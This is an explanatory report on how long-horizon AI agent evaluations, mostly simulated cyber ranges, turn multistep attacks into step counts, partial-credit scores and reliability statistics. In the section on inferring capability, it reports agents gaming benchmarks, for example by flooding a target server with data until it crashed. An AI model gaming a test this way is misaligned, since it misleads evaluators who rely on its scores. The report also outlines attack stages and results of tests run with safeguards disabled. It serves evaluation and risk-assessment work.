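# Measuring how long AI agents can work alone: step counts, partial credit and the risk claims built on them

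## What a long-task evaluation measures, and where a risk estimate can go wrong

A long-task evaluation tests whether an AI system can work through a chain of dependent stages without human help. Government institutes and AI developers run these tests to find out how much a system can do alone, and in particular whether it could carry out a dangerous task from beginning to end, such as breaking into a company's network. They report how many stages the system completed, what share of its attempts reached the goal, or how long a task it can handle (its "time horizon"). Policymakers and companies rely on these numbers when they judge risk. Getting from a count of completed stages to a judgement about risk takes a good deal of reasoning, and mistakes in that reasoning can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is.

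A long-task evaluation tests an agent, which is an AI model that works on a task through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and decides each next action itself. A language model only produces text. Software called a scaffold turns that text into commands, feeds the output back to the model, keeps some memory of what has happened and starts the loop again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

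Many of the best-known long tasks come from computer security, so take an invented one from there. Evaluators build a small simulated company network and put an agent on one employee's computer. Its objective is to steal the payroll database, and the evaluators divide the job into five steps:

1. Map the network and find the file server.
2. Find a password that somebody left in a shared document.
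3. Log in to the file server with it.
4. Gain administrator rights on that server.
5. Copy the payroll database to a machine outside the network.

A step is a stage that the evaluators defined in advance and can check, and one step might take the model hundreds of commands. A run is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the objective, gives up, or uses up its token budget, the most text the model may process in that run (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Evaluators should check the state of the network, not the agent's own account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent that announces a successful booking has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

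Say the evaluators make ten runs. All ten get through step 3, six get through step 4, and three get through step 5. The completion rate, meaning the share of runs that reach the final objective, is 30%. But the average run completes 3.9 of the five steps, which is 78%. Evaluators who give partial credit, a score for the steps reached in a run that fell short, would report something near 78% for the same ten runs. (They often call a step, or group of steps, that earns partial credit a milestone.)

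### From single puzzles to chains

Evaluators started with a simpler test, the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag", from a vulnerable system. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) said that CTFs are appealing because a computer can grade the answer by matching the string. Ghanem also listed their limits. CTFs mostly run on Linux, on a handful of machines that can all reach one another. They contain few real red herrings and rarely include the monitoring that a company would use to catch an intruder.

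Each of the five payroll steps could be a CTF of its own. An agent might solve all five puzzles and still fail on the network, because the network requires skills that the puzzles don't test. The agent has to work out for itself that the shared documents matter. It has to keep track of the password from step 2 and use it in step 3, perhaps after thousands of lines of unrelated output. If the password has expired, it has to notice, go back and try another way in. A puzzle removes much of this work, because its author has already picked the target and the solver knows there is a weakness to find.

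In April 2025, the security training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and kept pace with the humans on simple one-step problems, but fell far behind on the final multistep ones.

AISI and others therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must chain many steps to reach an objective. One of AISI's, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Open ranges were slower to appear, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced eight to fill that gap, containing 156 internal machines. By then the older tests had largely stopped being useful for testing the most capable agents. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within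 four weeks. But Slater said testers were still "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

### The chain of inference

The reasoning from test to risk has five stages: step results, a score, a claim about what the agent can do, a claim about real targets, and an estimate of risk. Moving from each stage to the next requires an assumption, and each assumption can be wrong in a way that makes the risk estimate too high or too low.

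Treating 78% of steps completed as a 78% success rate overstates what the agent can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones but finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A score can also understate what an agent can do if the check recognises only the route the evaluators had in mind. An agent that found the payroll data in a forgotten backup might get no credit for it. Anthropic describes a real case in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy, got the customer a better result than the intended one, and failed the task as written. Anthropic also advises that when a frontier model scores 0% over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

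The next step is to infer capability from the score. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes, says this needs extra care with agent tests, and lists reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the test environment as issues. Cheating can also make a score overstate capability. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched records of past agent tests for cheating. On one benchmark, where the agent must exploit a known software flaw, at least 4.8% of the records contained a success that came from cheating. Some agents had simply flooded the server with data until it went down. On most of its benchmarks, though, CAISI found successful cheating relatively rare (at least 0.3% on a well-known set of capture-the-flag security challenges), so correcting for it would have changed the scores of models of that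 time only modestly.

Tests may well understate a model's ability by more at this point. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual token budget, and scores on several benchmarks kept climbing well past the usual limit. A run may therefore fail only because the budget ran out. A weak scaffold has a similar effect. If it throws away old output to save space, the agent may lose the password it found in step 2, and the evaluators will record a failure by the model. To avoid such failures, evaluators work on prompts, tools and budget to bring out what a model can do, which they call elicitation.

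The main reason a risk estimate can overstate the threat to real targets is that the test network was undefended. AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges had no active defenders and that agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tried adding a defender, itself an AI agent. In one scenario, the defender kept the attackers out of all 15 machines. In another, the attackers still got in, but they needed three times as long and took 45% fewer machines. One of the two conditions under which OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" is that it can devise and execute new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Success on an undefended range cannot establish that a model meets this condition.

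A range can also be harder to attack than a real network. If it contains only the weaknesses its builders planted, an agent may have fewer ways in than it would on a real network, and a scoring system that counts only those weaknesses will miss anything else the agent finds. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* found other weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws in popular software. A real attacker could also help the agent when it got stuck, which the test forbids.

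The last step is to turn a claim about targets into an estimate of risk, which depends on who would use the agent, how often they would try, and what would stop them. Results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, could lead to an estimate that is too high or too low. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, although it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so treating the result as the risk from the public version would overstate that risk. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But the quickest run cost an estimated $50 in computing, so an attacker could afford many runs against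 many companies, and an estimate that assumes one attempt on one target would be too low.

A test with no defender can make a risk estimate too high, and a tight token budget can make it too low. These errors won't necessarily cancel, because they can differ in size, so evaluators have to measure each one.

### Four claims that people confuse

Much confusion about these tests comes from treating four different claims as one: that the agent can do each step, that it has finished the chain once, that it finishes reliably, and that it would succeed against a real target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, reports results that bear on all four. The model solved 20 of 22 short, self-contained challenges at least once. It succeeded at least once on nine of ten long attack scenarios, and its average success rate across the ten was 59%. It also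 solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, but none in the hardest group. Someone could quote either "nine out of ten" or "59%" and describe the same attack scenarios correctly. Even the 38% is not a success rate against companies, because those challenges concern individual products, and the browser tests ran with a standard protection turned off.

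One success proves that an agent can complete a task, and for a dangerous task that may be the most important thing to know. But it proves little about the next attempt. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that a single success may reflect luck. The research behind that comment, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), ran 15 models five times per task on general-assistant and customer-service work. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. Those were not hacking tasks, and the pattern need not hold everywhere. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, according to Thesis9. But twelve straight successes are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with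 a true success rate as low as 78%. An agent with that rate would have only about an 8% chance of succeeding ten more times in a row.

Two measures keep "at least once" and "every time" apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then

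pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The payroll agent's success rate is 30%, the same rate that AISI recorded for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. The chance that three runs all fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so pass@3 is 66%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, so pass^3 is 2.7%. With ten runs, pass@10 is 97% and pass^10 is about six in a million.

This arithmetic treats 30% as the true success rate, but three successes in ten runs fit any true rate from roughly 7% to 65%. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, instead estimates both measures directly from the runs. Ten runs contain 120 possible groups of three. Only one group is all successes, which gives a pass^3 of 0.8%, and 85 include at least one success, which gives a pass@3 of 71%.

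Averaging success rates across different tasks can also distort reliability estimates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of its work and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Calculating from that average gives a 73% chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) and a 4% chance of three successes (pass^3). Calculating each task separately and then taking the weighted average gives 61% and 13%. Using the average success rate therefore overstates how much retries help and understates how consistent the agent is.

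Runs on a single task can also fail together. Anthropic has noticed that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy. If a slow server or a faulty tool makes all three runs fail together, pass@3 falls below 66% and pass^3 rises above 2.7%.

The relevant measure depends on who is running the agent. A company that lets an agent handle refunds unsupervised needs a high pass^k. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, so pass@k better reflects the risk. But if the network has a working alarm, the first failed run may alert the defenders, who can then change the passwords and close the way in before the second run starts.

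## How a cyber range turns an attack into a count of steps

The designers of a cyber range build a network, choose an attack path through it and decide where each step ends. A score such as 22 of 32 steps depends on those choices as well as on the agent.

### Building the range

Designers start with the network. Most CTFs have a set-up too simple to imitate a company's network well. In the 2025 talk, Ghanem said that AISI instead uses physical servers running a hypervisor, a program that hosts many virtual machines. Each virtual machine stands in for one computer on an invented company's network. The designers can then combine Windows with Linux, install ordinary software that lacks security updates, and put firewalls between parts of the network so that an agent on one machine cannot see most of the others. The Last Ones, AISI's corporate range, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate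 sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Next they plant a route, which is a series of weaknesses that each give the agent something it needs to exploit the next. Ghanem's example was a document on one part of the network that reveals the layout of the other parts. Ghanem said that ranges a program assembles from interchangeable pieces tend to lack such connections, because somebody has to design the connections with the whole network in mind. The security firm SpecterOps, which AISI credits with designing and building its ranges, says on its product page *Cyber Ranges for AI* that its scenarios come from attacks its staff have carried out on clients' networks. This may well make each stage realistic, but a real company wouldn't necessarily have all of those weaknesses in a row.

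The designers then divide the route into steps. Ghanem said that evaluators began breaking tasks into checkpoints to see how far a failing agent had got. Each checkpoint needs a test that a computer can run, such as whether the agent now controls a particular machine. For an industrial range, where the test might concern a physical effect, Ghanem suggested simulating the small controllers that run machinery and checking whether the agent had affected them.

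Designers have a lot of freedom in how they divide an attack into steps. *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes Irregular's system for rating the difficulty of attack scenarios, recommends that each step centre on a single skill, such as gathering information or finding a flaw in software. A failure then points to the skill the agent lacked.

The 32 steps of The Last Ones run from a first look around the network to full control of it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* lists the main stages. The agent starts with reconnaissance and attacks on web applications, then steals credentials and moves between machines. Later it must reverse-engineer software (work out how a program functions without its source code) and compromise the system the company uses to build and release its own programs. Finally, it gets data out. AISI also groups the steps into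 larger milestones, and its progress chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, places step 32 at milestone 9. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The designers estimate how long a human expert would need. AISI's estimate for The Last Ones is about 20 hours, but this is a judgement and could be quite inaccurate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which deals mainly with shorter tasks, AISI says it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, which could be too high or too low. Twenty hours over 32 steps averages about 38 minutes a step, but most steps could take much more or less time than that.

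The designers also choose where the attack begins. AISI's agents start inside the network, as if somebody had already broken in. Ghanem explained that attackers have many ways of getting in, and that AISI wanted to know what an agent could do afterwards. Starting inside makes the test easier than a whole attack. As of that talk, though, AISI did not test whether an agent could get further by deceiving the company's employees, so the agent lacked a method that real intruders use.

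Finally, the evaluators give the agent its tools and an objective and let it run, for up to 100 million tokens in AISI's case. They record how far it got, reset the network and start again.

### What agents have done on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The table gives the main results from AISI's reports of April to August 2026, in order of publication. The last two rows come from AISI's joint assessment with CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

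| Source | Model | Range | Runs that finished | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| AISI, April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| AISI, April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none | – |
| AISI, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| AISI, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
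| AISI, May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July, updated August | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July, updated August | Most capable US models | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The checkpoint (saved version of a model) that AISI tested in May had the same name as the one it tested in April but finished twice as often. With only ten runs each, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to chance, because no model had finished that range before.

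The number of runs behind an average also varies. In April, AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each at the full budget, but GPT-5.3-Codex, Opus 4.5 and two other models only five times. It stopped Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at a tenth of the budget. Some lines on the same chart can therefore be much more reliable than others.

The July and August results concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot withdraw such a model or watch how people use it, so the institutes want to know how far it trails the best closed models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, fell short of Sonnet 4.5. Then Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished the range once. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them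 closed.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because it made no special effort to adapt its setup to them. AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with safeguards switched off, as AISI did on Zero Energy.

### How the cuts change the score

In the payroll example, the agent completed an average of 3.9 of the five steps over ten runs, or 78%. In every run it completed the first step, which was to map the network and find the file server. Suppose the designers had split that step into five: list the machines, identify their operating systems, see which services they offer, work out which one stores files, and confirm that it is reachable. The range would then have nine steps, and the same ten runs would average 7.9 of them, or 88%, even though the agent did nothing differently and still finished in 30% of runs.

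Splitting a hard stage lowers the score. If the designers had left the first step whole and split the last one, copying the database out, into five parts, the three successful runs would get credit for all five. If the other seven runs got credit for none of them, the average would be 5.1 out of nine, or 57%. The same ten runs can therefore score 57%, 78% or 88%, depending on how the designers divide the attack into steps.

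Dividing the attack into steps differently can change which of two agents scores higher. For example, one agent might complete exactly three of the five payroll steps in every run, while a second finishes the whole attack in half its runs and stops after the first step in the other half. Both average three steps, or 60%. If the evaluators split step 2 into five steps, the first agent leads by 78% to 56%. If they split step 5 into five instead, the second leads by 56% to 33%. The ranking can change only because the evaluators average over runs that ended at different points. If they compared single runs of a strictly ordered chain, the agent that got further would score higher however they divided the steps.

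Percentages from different ranges are therefore hard to compare. One step is 3% of The Last Ones and 14% of Cooling Tower. Results within The Last Ones are safer to compare because every model faces the same 32 steps. The gap between 11 steps and 28.5 is so large that no sensible way of dividing the attack would close it, but the one-step gap between Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, at 16 and 17, could well depend on how the attack is divided.

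### Steps of unequal difficulty

The steps of The Last Ones require different amounts of work. TechInformed notes that the later ones take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, but these probably represent less than half of the 20 hours.

Irregular's SOLVE+ shows how unequal steps can be. Experts rate each step for difficulty on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10, and a formula combines the ratings into one score for the scenario:

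scenario score = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the ratings of the n steps, and P is a separate rating for how much planning the whole operation requires. Because the formula uses exponentials, the hardest steps dominate, and a step rated 0 adds nothing.

Irregular applied this to a published ten-step scenario modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step, moving to a second machine with stolen credentials, was rated 3.4. The next hardest was rated 3.0, and a later data-collection step only 0.8. The planning rating was 4.2, and the scenario's total was 5.4. Inside the logarithm, each step adds e^s − 1, where s is its rating. That is 29 for the hardest step and 1.2 for the data-collection step. The two hardest steps contribute about half of what all ten add, whereas a plain count would give them a fifth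 of the marks.

Weighting by difficulty would also remove most of the effect of splitting steps. Splitting the easy collection step into five, each still rated 0.8, raises the scenario's score by only about 0.05, whereas in a plain count it raises that stage's share of the marks from 10% to 36%. SOLVE+ rates scenarios, not agents, but evaluators could use its ratings as weights. Those weights would reflect difficulty for humans, which is an imperfect guide to difficulty for models. AISI observes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

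When steps are unequal, a model can also score fairly well without ever reaching the last one. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that UK AISI and CAISI used alongside the range, grades attempts to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The scale for each flaw has 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% without reaching the last step on any flaw, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

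A step count can miss difficulty that lies between the steps. If designers add a dozen tempting dead ends to a network, the attack becomes harder, but the number of steps stays the same.

### Skipped and reordered steps

Steps are harder to count when an agent leaves the expected route. An agent in the payroll network might find an administrator's password in the shared document, log in with full rights, and copy the database without needing step 4. Evaluators who record the furthest step reached would give it five out of five. Those who count the checks it passed might give it four, penalizing it for taking a quicker route.

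AISI's April report gives the average number of steps that Mythos Preview completed, while the joint assessment gives the step that Kimi K3 reached. The two measures agree when agents take the steps in order. TechInformed describes the chain in The Last Ones as largely sequential, so the difference there is probably small. It would matter more on a range that agents can complete in several ways. SpecterOps says that its scenarios have known completion paths but do not prescribe a method, so an agent could depart from the listed steps.

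One remedy is to replace the list with a tree. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes scenarios built on attack trees, which record what each step requires and which other steps it depends on. Evaluators can then see that an agent with administrator rights has met the condition for copying the database, however it got them. Another remedy is to count the machines that attackers take over, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did. This measure also makes sense on a range like Zero Energy, which AISI built without a planted route.

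### When one obstacle hides the rest

In a chain, an agent that fails at one step never attempts the later ones, so its score doesn't show whether it could have done them. For example, AISI built the Cooling Tower range to test attacks on industrial systems, and the Mythos Preview checkpoint that it tested in April could not finish it. AISI reported that the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary office-IT sections, and warned that the result did not necessarily show any weakness at attacking industrial systems.

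The newer checkpoint completed the range three times in May, which shows that it could do the industrial part, because the range can't be finished without it. Those runs don't show that the April version could have done it too. If someone had taken the April result as evidence that factories or power stations were safe, that conclusion would have been out of date about a month later, when a model with the same name finished the range.

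GLM-5.2's results on The Last Ones are harder to interpret. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. If the range had ended at step 11, the two models would have looked equal. AISI says that the record of steps alone cannot show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long operation going. On AISI's short, self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, so its individual skills seem comparable. This is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because the short tasks may not include whatever the next step on The Last Ones required.

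Evaluators can learn more by getting the agent past the obstacle. They can start a new run beyond it, with the passwords and access the agent would have gained by then, or have a person watch the run and give hints. Ghanem said AISI already used hints on single puzzles to judge how close an agent was to solving them. If GLM-5.2 completed steps 13 to 20 after a hint at step 12, that would suggest it had stalled for lack of one skill. If it soon got lost again, it would more likely have trouble with long operations in general. Either result would also help estimate the risk from a human attacker who works with the agent and can supply the missing step.

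## What partial credit says about finishing the whole task

Partial credit is most useful when no run finishes. The completion rate is then zero whether the agent failed at the first step or the last, while the number of steps completed shows how far it got. But it is hard to estimate the chance of finishing the whole task from that number.

### Four ways to score the same runs

Take the ten payroll runs again. Four stopped after step 3, three stopped after step 4, and three finished. Suppose a human expert would need one hour for each of the first three steps, four hours to gain administrator rights and three hours to copy the database out, which makes ten hours in all. The evaluators could then report any of these scores:

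| Score | How to calculate it | Payroll result |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only | Share of runs that finished | 30% |
| Steps weighted by human time | Expert hours for the completed steps, out of ten, averaged over the runs | 63% |
| Mean steps | Steps completed, out of five, averaged over the runs | 78% |
| Furthest milestone | Latest step that any run completed | Step 5 of 5 |

Final success is usually the measure closest to what a risk assessor wants to know, since an intruder who stops at step 4 doesn't have the payroll data (though administrator rights on the server are already useful). But on hard tasks it produces mostly zeros. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computer tasks, and ten of the models completed none of them with full marks. Two of those ten, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, never reached 95% of the marks on any task. Partial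 credit still separates these two, because Kimi K2.6 averaged 25% of the marks, with a highest score of 94% on any task, while Grok 4.20 averaged 10%. For similar reasons, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes that evaluators switch to a weighted subtask score when pass^k is near zero.

Even the number of tasks a model finishes depends on the pass mark. Li and colleagues usually count a run as a pass if it earns at least 95% of the marks. By that standard the best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 of the 46 tasks. It would have passed nine if the pass mark had been 100%.

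Mean steps reflects gradual improvement, so it works well for following a series of models on one task, but it is a poor guide to which of two agents finishes more often. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 everyday and professional computer tasks, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). The gap in completions is only about six tasks, so some of it may be luck. Stronger evidence is that no model in the comparison finished any task that takes people more than 163 minutes, even though partial scores stayed high.

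Li and colleagues likewise found that ranking models by average marks and by passes gave only moderately similar orders (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means identical orders). They also counted 90 near-misses, runs that earned between 75% and 95% of the marks, against 50 passes. They expect near-misses to be an early sign of gains in the pass rate. That seems plausible, but an agent can get stuck at 90% for a long time if the last check is the hard one.

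Weighting steps by human time gives more credit for the laborious parts of an attack. Like weighting by difficulty, it also removes most of the reward for splitting an easy step. But it requires a time estimate for every step, not just a total such as AISI's 20 hours for The Last Ones. Time-weighted scores are also easy to misread. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work, applies weights to whole tasks, not to the steps within them. Its human workers score 27.79 without weights, 54.45 with time weights and 144.61 with price weights, and readers can't compare those figures without knowing how each was scaled. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such tests, therefore asks evaluators to state where the weights come from, at what level they apply, and how the score is normalised.

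The furthest milestone shows what the agent has managed at least once. AISI's progress chart for The Last Ones, which The Decoder reproduces, uses dashed lines for the best attempts, and two of these reach step 32. But a best attempt, like pass@k, improves with the number of runs. An agent that finishes 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one finish in five runs and an 88% chance in twenty. If one agent's best of five runs were compared with another's best of twenty, the difference would mostly reflect the number of runs.

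The share of runs that finish the task can't exceed the average score, because every finished run earns full credit. But the average score sets almost no minimum for that share. On a 32-step range, an agent that always stopped after step 31 would average 97% without ever finishing.

### The runs behind an average of 22 steps

AISI's April average of 22 steps for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones means 220 steps over ten runs. The three runs that finished all 32 steps account for 96 of those, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 17.7 each. (If AISI rounded its average to the nearest whole step, the figure for the seven lies between 17.0 and 18.4.)

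The average combines three runs that finished the task with seven that stopped, on average, a little past halfway. An average of 22 over ten runs is compatible with any number of finished runs from zero to six, so you can't tell from it whether the model reliably gets two thirds of the way through or sometimes finishes and otherwise stops earlier.

The seven unfinished runs could have stopped at very different steps. AISI's chart shades the range between the worst run and the best, which doesn't show where the others stopped. If all seven got stuck at step 17 or 18, one obstacle is probably responsible, and a small improvement in one skill could raise the completion rate a lot. If four reached step 28 and three stopped at step 4, the average would still be 17.7, but a single obstacle wouldn't explain the results. AISI could settle this by publishing the last step each run reached.

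Mythos Preview's three finished runs also account for most of its lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished. Those runs contributed about 48 of the 60 extra steps that Mythos Preview completed over ten runs. The other seven runs got less than two steps further, on average, than Opus's runs did. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because it excludes that model's best runs but none of Opus's. Still, Mythos Preview's advantage came mainly from sometimes completing the whole second half of the attack, so "six more steps on average" is misleading.

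### How much ten runs can establish

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often recommend the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share of successes and n the number of runs, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 of 10 this gives about 11% to 60%. A more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 7% to 65%. The simplest textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when no run succeeds, because it then gives an interval of exactly zero to zero. The Wilson interval for 0 of 10 runs from zero to 28%. Opus 4.6's ten failures on The Last Ones therefore can't rule out a model that finishes one time in four.

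The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs in May, with a Wilson interval of about 31% to 83%. This interval and the April one overlap from 31% to 60%. Overlap doesn't prove that the two rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time, given nine successes in twenty runs. A 95% interval for the difference (Newcombe's method, which builds on Wilson's) puts the newer checkpoint between 12 percentage points worse and 60 points better.

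The Last Ones results are therefore consistent with a large improvement, a small one or none. Other evidence, such as the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, suggests that the two checkpoints were not equally capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and a much stronger later one, and attributes some of the public disagreement about the model to people having tested different versions. This account would fit AISI's figures, since GPT-5.5 and the April checkpoint both finished 3 of 10. The improvement was probably real, but the evidence for it comes from several tests taken together.

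Evaluators would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, which gets expensive at up to 100 million tokens a run. They can also spread runs over many tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks. This gives a precise estimate of the average rate but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about any single task. AISI examined evaluation data with this nested structure, where runs sit within tasks and tasks within subject areas. It concluded that conventional analysis doesn't measure the uncertainty at each level properly and can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. Similarly, a Wilson interval for ten runs on one network reflects only chance variation across those runs, and a different network could give a rate well outside it.

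### Estimating a success rate when no run finishes

For dangerous tasks, evaluators may want to know whether an agent's chance of success is one in a hundred or one in a million, and ten failures can't distinguish these. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to solve this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* sets out their procedure, in which each method is a fallback for the one before:

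1. Run the whole task several times and report the share of successes.
2. If no run succeeds, use the milestone method, which estimates the chance of passing each milestone separately.
3. For any milestone that the agent never passes, use expert best-of-N, in which a human expert helps the agent choose its actions.
4. If that fails too, take a solution written by a human and calculate how likely the model would have been to write exactly that. This ignores every other solution, so the result may be many orders of magnitude too low.

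In the milestone method, the evaluators first write down milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. They then start the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones. On the payroll network, they might hand it the password from step 2 and see how often it gets into the file server. They repeat this many times per milestone and multiply the rates:

P(finish) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 2) × … × P(n | n − 1)

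Here P(2 | 1) is the chance that an agent which has passed milestone 1 goes on to pass milestone 2. The product is right only if it doesn't matter how the agent passed the earlier milestones.

Testing each milestone separately wastes fewer runs than testing the whole task. Say a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one time in 20, so that it finishes the task one time in 400. A hundred full runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and about 95 of them would fail at the first milestone, so they would provide no data on the second. A hundred runs at each milestone would take roughly the same amount of computing and, according to *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5.

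Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the milestone method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using ten programming, logic and mathematics tasks easy enough that the true success rate could be measured. The agents ran on GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. When a full run counted as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the right order, the true rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer was graded, the estimate was too low on seven of the ten, with the true rate above the interval each time. On a task about quantities of freon, for example, the agent got the final answer right in 91% of runs, but the milestone estimate was 56%.

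The estimates were too low because the agents could succeed in ways the milestones didn't allow for. Some did the steps in a different order or guessed an intermediate result, and one worked in marathons per hour where the graders expected kilometres per hour. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a natural sequence, so the bias could well be larger on open-ended tasks. It should be smallest on tasks that can really be done in only one way. The example in the longer account is one of Phuong's own tasks, in which the agent has to download Bitcoin wallet software, create a wallet and generate an address.

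The prepared starting points can make the estimate too low or too high. On the hardest of the ten tasks, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their work was poor. When the second stage started from that work, the overall estimate was 0.1%, against a true rate of 1% under the strict grading. When it started from a solution written by a human, the estimate was 4.3%. An evaluator who prepares clean starting points could therefore overstate how well the agent would do when continuing from its own work.

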